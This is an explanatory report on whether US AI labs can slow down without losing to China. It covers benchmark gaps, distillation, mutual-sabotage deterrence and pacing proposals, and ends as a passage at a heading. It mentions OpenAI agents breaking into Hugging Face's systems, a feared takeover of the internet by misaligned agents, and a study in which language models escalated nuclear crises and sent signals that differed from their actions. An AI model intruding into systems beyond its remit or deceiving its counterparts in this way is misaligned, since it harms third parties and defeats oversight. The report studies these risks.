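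The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison includes models up to December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, scored 145.3. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the difference equals about seven and a half months of progress. But the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so the gap could be anywhere from one month to twelve.

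In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated from early test results that Kimi K3 matched American models released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The projected gap to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had launched in April, is larger. On the overall Chinese trend, a Chinese model would match it eleven months after its launch. On the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, it would take just under nine months.

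The forward-looking figure is more useful for judging a pause because it estimates how long the leader could stop advancing before its rival caught up. It is also less certain, because it depends on an estimated score for Mythos and on trends that may not last.

The choice of test can matter even more. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more weight to everyday coding and office tasks, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a gap of 3 per cent on another test, LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. A percentage gap doesn't measure how many months a follower needs to catch up, and scores bunch together when models get close to a test's maximum.

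By November the gap looked wider again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. According to the article, the gap could grow to nine months. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with those from the summer.

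Most of these estimates date a model by its public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

### How much does China get from American progress?

ChinaTalk's analysis starts from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power, or compute, as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months through distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one.

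Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to the lead. If American labs gave up half their compute, the lead that compute alone would give them would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If they gave up three quarters, it would fall to six and a half. They would lose this ground only once if compute then grew at the same rate on both sides. If they stopped completely, they would keep losing ground for as long as the stop lasted.

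A compute advantage can be converted only roughly into months of lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, while IFP's figures imply about eleven months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls between 16-fold and 60-fold each year. At those rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present models in eight to twelve months without buying more chips. Part of that fall may come from copying, so a follower working alone might take longer.

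Good evidence shows that distillation can work. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's result.

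But a large number of messages doesn't show how much the firms learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that developers mostly use distillation for routine work such as cleaning up data they already have. It calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic had reported by then "very mixed".

ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following somewhat above IFP's figure, because Chinese labs can also buy training material for a fraction of its original price once it is a few months old, and use methods that American labs have already shown to work. They may also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without all this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

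### A three-month pause

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the gap today matters less than the gap there would be if American companies slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and stops for three months. An independent rival makes three months of progress and cuts the lead to four months. If half of the rival's progress stops when the leader stops, the rival makes only one and a half months of progress, and the lead falls to five and a half months.

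A more realistic rival could keep copying the models the leader has already released. Suppose copying supplies half of the rival's progress when it is seven months behind, and proportionately less as the gap closes. During the pause, the rival would at first progress as fast as before, then gradually slow.

| Rival | Lead after a three-month pause | Lead a year after the leader resumes | Pause that would let the rival draw level |
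|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 7 months |
| Half its progress stops with the leader's | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 14 months |
| Half its progress comes from copying, and copying slows as the gap closes | 4.3 months | 5.9 months | About 10 months |

While the leader slows, a rival that copies it gains most of the ground that an independent rival would. Once the leader resumes, the copying rival is too close behind to learn much from it, so the rival falls back towards its old position.

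IFP's estimate implies that copying eliminates half of the lead that compute would otherwise give the United States. That doesn't mean copying supplies half of China's speed, so the estimate can't show which row is closest to the truth. Perhaps copying can never bring a Chinese lab closer than six and a half months behind the newest American model. Chinese labs would then stall during an American pause until their own research caught up with what they had copied, and a three-month pause wouldn't reduce the American lead. Or copying may give Chinese labs a fixed boost on top of their own work, in which case they would continue at full speed and the United States would lose three months of its lead.

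American labs could instead keep developing models but wait longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese labs, and perhaps widen it. If distillation gains Chinese labs six months and American labs hold each model back for an extra six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to distill. The American labs lose sales during the delay.

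Developers can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic claims that new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the safeguards may reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 per cent. It expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, they may also push Chinese labs to develop models without relying on American ones. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes how Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because he thought that copying would let it catch up with them but not overtake them. Cutting off distillation could therefore increase the American lead now but cause American developers to lose more ground if they pause later.

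### What has holding back cost companies?

Several American companies held back models or delayed training in 2026. Most of the information about their reasons and internal schedules comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to the company's documentation, and a limited launch followed on 7 April. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos. Fable 5 was still one of the top two models on the Artificial Analysis index after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July. Anthropic therefore stayed near the front despite waiting three and a half months between internal use and a general release. This is weak evidence about how much ground a developer loses by slowing, because Anthropic could keep developing and using its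 models while it waited.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. Z.ai, a Chinese rival, released GLM-5.3 that month. OpenAI still began to release its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index. We can't attribute that lead to the halt, because Anthropic already had a model at or near the top in September and outsiders don't know how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored.

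Anthropic then announced a delay of its own on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the start moved from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions. He denied that a security incident had prompted the decision and said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

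Amodei called a delay of this length "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China.

Those fractions may overstate the loss, because pretraining is only one part of development. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, which Anthropic can continue to apply to its existing models. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, which may slow its other work. These details come from Amodei's essay.

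A company that slows alone also doesn't benefit from its rivals' dependence on copying. If only Anthropic stops, Chinese labs can copy OpenAI and Google instead. The smaller losses in the table apply only if all the leading companies slow together.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, first listed less than two weeks earlier, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

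In September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so. Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample, if the company's account is accurate, though its public model was already in first place. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China.

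A company can fall quickly in the rankings without slowing down. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 dropped from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models.

### Do leads grow or fade?

A developer's lead could grow by itself if its AI helps build the next model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. At that pace, the company would lose about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay the year before.

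This doesn't necessarily make the lead longer in months. If a follower gets the same help from AI when it reaches the same stage, it can stay seven months behind, although those seven months now contain twice as much progress. The lead grows in months only if the leader has something the follower can't get later, such as far more compute for its AI researchers.

A leader that keeps its best models to itself can use them for research without letting rivals copy them. Anthropic has announced an experimental limit on this advantage. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. During the wait, Anthropic loses only the extra speed the new model would have given it, since it can continue research with older models.

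Other evidence suggests that leads fade. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put more effort into reproducing it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several labs likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own.

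An AI developer's lead may shrink fastest in coding. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but customers can still see the code the model writes and the actions it takes, and can test whether they work. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese labs seem to have copied the most in coding and to be closest to American labs there. Coding is also the skill that most helps an AI do AI research, so the skill most likely to widen a lead is one of the easiest to copy.

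Past trends don't establish how much ground a developer would lose by slowing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla compared downloadable models, many of them Chinese, with closed models by the length of task each could complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. The downloadable models were about 4.4 months behind, but the length of task they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the downloadable models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

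Forecasts by the analyst scaling01, all only months old, disagree about whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. On the Epoch index, Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year even without Mythos, while Z.ai was gaining 16 and Moonshot 14, so at those rates the Chinese labs would never catch up. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trends had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027.

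### Whom does time favour?

The case that time favours the United States rests mainly on chips and money. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest just over $53 billion in three years. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

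China's access to foreign chips is also shrinking. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. The United States has tightened the rules on renting, and Nvidia has begun tracking where its chips are. If China lost both sources, the American advantage in compute would rise from 16 to about 29 times. By IFP's conversion, that would add almost three months to the lead.

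Tencent has said that the chip shortage will slow the training of its models, and Alibaba thinks its own could worsen over the next two years. Smaller labs are in more danger, because they make no profit and need new models to attract investment. These labs may find other places to rent chips, however, and the largest companies have stockpiles.

Anthropic argues that democracies could secure a commanding lead by 2028 if they tighten chip controls and stop distillation, and that China could otherwise compete near the frontier. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

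The case for China rests on longer-term trends. China added 429 gigawatts of electricity generation in a single year, according to City Journal's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China*, so power is less likely to limit its data centres. Its companies are also moving to Chinese chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and Alibaba increasingly trains its models on chips from its own subsidiary. American restrictions hurt these companies now but give them more reason to build a domestic supply.

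Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts that its models will be somewhat worse and tries to put them to use faster in factories, robots and weapons. China already leads in many kinds of advanced manufacturing, so a country with slightly better models might still fall behind in applying them.

Both forecasts could be right. The United States may extend its lead over the next year or two, and China may overtake it in the following decade. In that case, American companies would have the most room to slow in the next few years, while their advantage in chips is large. But the United States would also have a reason to hurry if it believed it could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

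How much a developer loses by slowing depends on whether the race has a finish line. If AI keeps improving without any decisive breakthrough, the leader gets a continuing benefit in proportion to its lead. A three-month pause that cut the lead from seven months to five and a half might then lose it about a fifth of that benefit. If the first country to reach some threshold takes everything, the size of the lead matters only at that moment. A leader seven months ahead of an independent rival could pause for three months and still win, but it would lose everything if its lead were really only two months.

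## Would a rival sabotage an AI project before it got too far ahead?

A country that falls behind in AI can try to stop the leader by sabotaging its data centres or even bombing them. In models of preventive war, a state attacks when it expects to lose a lot of power at once, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) might shift power that quickly. Some researchers therefore argue that the threat of sabotage will keep countries from racing to build ASI.

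### The case for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. According to the paper, the United States and China are already in this position.

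They argue that a state's ASI project threatens its rivals whether or not the state keeps control of the ASI. If it kept control, it could develop new weapons faster than others could respond, perhaps including defences that made rivals' nuclear forces useless. If it lost control, the ASI would endanger everyone.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is most concerned about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. It suggests that a recursion could compress a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a leader that started one seven months before its rival would make what used to be almost six years of progress before the rival could start its own, so a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in power.

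A rival could start with espionage and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and that the leading side could do little to protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

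A state that expects to lose its project in this way has little reason to start it, so they predict a stalemate that postpones ASI. The stalemate requires a shared understanding of the threat but no treaty. To make it safer, they want governments to say in advance what would provoke a response, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

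In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that MAIM, unlike nuclear mutual assured destruction, doesn't depend on retaliation, because the rival acts before the leader can do any harm. They call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the rival would be acting to avoid a future loss of power, so MAIM is a threat of prevention rather than preemption.

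### Deciding before it is too late

Companies train larger models every year for commercial reasons, and a bid for dominance might look much the same until near the end. The leader keeps building while the rival tries to work out which of the two it is seeing. The rival has to act before the leader is too far ahead to stop, and it may not realise when that has happened.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader is making a bid for dominance, which would do the rival 100 units of harm if it succeeded. Attacking would do the rival 30 units of harm whether or not the attack was needed, and would work only if it came before the project passed the point of no return. The rival could instead watch for another month. If the project is harmless, there is a 20 per cent chance that this will become clear during the month, so waiting avoids an expected 3 units of harm (0.5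 × 0.2 × 30). If the project is a bid for dominance, there is a 4 per cent chance that it will pass the point of no return during the month, so waiting adds an expected 2 units of harm (0.5 × 0.04 × 100). The rival should therefore wait, but if the chance of passing that point were above 6 per cent, it should attack now.

Faster progress and poor intelligence about the project therefore both make the rival less willing to wait. If a month of watching had only a 10 per cent chance of showing that a harmless project was harmless, the limit would fall from 6 per cent to 3 per cent. Ambiguity protects the leader only if the rival expects to learn more soon or isn't already very suspicious. In this example, the rival won't attack if it puts the chance of a bid for dominance below 30 per cent.

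Two states with advanced AI projects may each have to decide whether to sabotage the other's. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how this could lead to a spiral. Each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to a breakthrough, so it concludes that it had better attack first. Each also knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

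### Can a rival see how far the leader has got?

Chips, data centres and the amount of computing power in use are the easiest things to monitor. But AI Frontiers argues that new algorithms can matter as much, and these are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, built with far less infrastructure than American companies used. Advanced research is also spread over many laboratories, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

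Because a rival's progress is hard to judge, a country could attack the wrong project or act too late. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack it. Or it might miss a new type of model and do nothing until China was too far ahead. More spying might not help, because an operation that measures a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, and the rival may not be able to tell which was the aim.

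Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to build ASI rather than MAIM. They argue that states would be tempted to attack on bad information even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence, and that inspections would reduce that temptation. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work, because their version depends on states seeing enough to avoid serious mistakes.

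It isn't clear how states would get the inspections either. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state could demand them by threatening sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this circular, because the state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Good espionage could provide that information instead. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a government may already be able to learn a good deal. But according to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, so China may find it easier than the United States to make a believable threat.

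### Where would the line be?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney make this comparison in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and it leads to the same problem as Schelling's salami tactics. If the leader's systems take over a little more of its research each month, no single month gives the rival a clear reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering behind new models.

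Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the start of an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that a threat can work without an exact red line. For example, American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive the attack would have to be.

But vagueness works less well against gradual progress. A state can avoid a blurred line by staying far away from it, but AI companies move towards this one by improving their products. MIRI also objects that a recursion comes too late to serve as a warning, because it might lead to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between the recursion and the advantage. If they are right, a rival has time to act, though perhaps not to climb the whole ladder. If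 the ladder had five steps a month apart and a rival took two months to detect the recursion, it would reach the last step six months after the recursion began.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can monitor both more easily than they can monitor research. But states would find such a rule harder to accept because it would also delay useful AI.

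### What if sabotage only buys time?

Sabotage may not stop a project for long. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. They can also rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about AI races, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

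Delaying the leader may be enough for a rival that is also racing to build ASI. If the rival is seven months behind and sabotage halves the leader's speed, it will catch up after fourteen months. A rival that wants nobody to build ASI gains much less from the same attack.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if completed. A state should start it if the chance of finishing is above 20 per cent, so sabotage deters the state only if it works more than 80 per cent of the time. If the rival also threatened to inflict 60 in damage elsewhere whenever the sabotage succeeded, a success rate above 50 per cent would be enough. For this reason,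 MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on threats beyond the AI project, which carry a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to divert money from research to security, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what it intended. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can replace it with a verifiable agreement, so repeated delays might be enough.

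Fortifying AI projects could also make the situation more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), mutual deterrence should slow both sides as long as each can damage the other's project by mild means. But if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, and would have to choose between doing nothing and starting something close to a war.

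### Would a government carry out the threat?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". Nobody has yet seen a superintelligent AI, and leaders are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They also can't be sure that an attack would end the other side's programme. Leaders might risk nuclear war if the rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves at great speed. But a threat to attack would then become believable only when there was little time left to act on it.

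Wildeford and Delaney add that the leader could deter the attack. In 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with such a threat, China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as proof that vague red lines can work, but here it would protect the leader against sabotage.

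Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments learn what ASI could do. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that states may come to see a bid for ASI as an act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They also point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks.

That makes the lower steps of the ladder fairly believable, but not the higher ones. The comparison with Iran is weaker than it looks, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes even when it was much stronger than either country, and a rival of the United States today would attack from a weaker position. Covert sabotage that slows both sides therefore seems more likely than either a stable stalemate or a strike on data centres.

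### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leader that fears sabotage has two broad options. One, described by Wildeford and Delaney, is to fortify its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation. They admit this is risky. In the example of the rival deciding whether to wait, secrecy makes an early attack more likely if the rival is already suspicious.

The other option is for the leader to convince its rivals that it won't use AI to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls such use of AI "trampling" and examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it won't do this. Any such promise runs into the commitment problem. The leader's intentions may also change if a new government takes office or the present one becomes more ambitious as its power grows.

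Giving up something valuable to show good faith doesn't always reassure a leader's rivals. An aggressive leader gains even more than a peaceful one by avoiding an attack, because it keeps the chance to dominate its rivals later. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful leader would make, so rivals can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of leader they face.

A deposit works better, at least in theory. The leader could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. If dominating its rivals would be worth 80 to an aggressive leader, a deposit of 50 wouldn't restrain it but one of 100 would. A peaceful leader would expect to get the deposit back. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal, but warn that the gains from dominance might exceed any deposit a state could afford. Someone would also have to be able to keep the assets from a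 state that had just become overwhelmingly powerful.

The strongest reassurance would be to make it impossible to trample on other countries' sovereignty, for example by building only AI systems that could not or would not help with it. Developers can't yet make a model refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also need to know that there were no secret systems, and that the approved ones weren't producing inventions with military uses and wouldn't help build less restrained successors. A more modest step is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave. This wouldn't bind a determined government, but it would give rivals some evidence of its present intentions.

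Partial reassurance may be enough because rivals are uncertain about more than the leader's intentions. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 75 per cent chance that the leader would get there first, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then trample others. The chance of all three is 36 per cent, above the 30 per cent at which the rival in the earlier example starts to consider an attack. To get below that threshold, the leader only has to persuade the rival that the chance of being trampled is under 50 per cent. If the rival were certain that AI would be decisive and that the leader would get there first, that chance would have to be under 30 per cent. The reassurance only has to last until the rival catches up or finds some other protection.

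### What language models did when they faced a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put language models through simulated nuclear crises with and without a deadline, an experiment nobody can run with real leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself.

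Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They chose at the same time from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these actions from below zero to 1,000. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only that player knew it was an accident. Nine games had no stated deadline, and twelve had one.

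| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median of its highest action in each game | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (beyond threatening all-out nuclear war) |
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, even while it was losing, and its opponents took advantage. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply as defeat approached. Its opponents often failed to predict this because they had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier caution as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened all-out nuclear war and won.

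Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose it but reached that level twice, both times because the simulation turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange.

The deadline may not explain all of the change. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so games with and without one also had different stakes. Some scenarios without a deadline still included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again, which is a kind of time pressure. There were also few games. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chance of winning, a split at least as uneven as its 0 of 4 and 6 of 8 would still occur about 6 per cent of the time.

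The results are very weak evidence of how human leaders would act. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, whereas no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, though Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. An earlier study that Payne cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A nuclear war could not harm the models, and they did not have to play through its aftermath if the game ended at the deadline. Payne's study is more useful as a warning to governments that want AI advice in a crisis, since a model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline may be less cautious with one.

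## What lets a side slow down without losing?

Sabotage would probably slow an AI race only for a while, and it could start a war. A side that wants more time can instead try to reduce the disadvantage of slowing down. Time pressure comes from how the sides' relative strength is changing, how much a side loses in each further period, any deadline, and the advantage of moving first. Most of the remedies proposed for the AI race would change at least one of these.

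### Spending a lead

A leader can slow down without changing any of the four, as long as it gives up less than its lead. Suppose it is seven months ahead of an independent rival. If it stops completely, the rival catches up after seven months. If it works at half speed, the rival catches up after 14 months, during which the leader makes seven months of progress. Either way, safety researchers get seven months more than they would have at full speed.

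The leader also has to decide when to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks developers can learn a great deal from today's models. But a leader that waits to study still better models has less time before models become dangerous. Writing in September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, could take over the whole internet.

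He hoped that slowing would gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A seven-month lead over China is too short for that if Chinese labs would keep advancing at full speed. A single company can delay for much less time without losing its lead, because its nearest American rivals are usually closer. To gain a year or more, the leader has to persuade its rivals to slow too, or find a way to slow them.

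### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company can promise to slow down if its rivals do. If they refuse, it loses nothing. If they accept and keep their word, nobody gets ahead by racing while the others hold back, so the advantage of moving first shrinks.

Anthropic has moved towards promises of this kind. Until February 2026, its scaling policy, the published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that, after dropping the pledge, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American, it said that all the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he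 didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

His claim is hard to disprove, because a company that never wanted to pause could make the same offer if it expected its rivals to refuse. The condition that every rival joins is also hard to meet. If a company has four rivals and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all four join is only 41 per cent.

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei took up the phrase in a September essay that proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.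 Amodei noted that companies would need government support for parts of the second, because some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for pacing, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Evaluators could make a later agreement easier to keep, since firms can sustain pacing more easily when they learn quickly about each other's progress. But admitting evaluators doesn't commit a company to a particular speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, so Hassabis's support for pacing had not stopped his company from using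 AI to speed up its own research.

Amodei also hopes that good practice will spread without any agreement, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in it. If he is right, restraint hurts a company less than it seems to, because it attracts staff and sometimes customers. This probably works better for practices that are easy to adopt than for giving up months of a lead.

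Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low to make that worthwhile.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slows equally, the leader stays in front, which gives the other companies a reason to want someone else to set the pace, even if the slowdown is a good idea.

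### A legal speed limit

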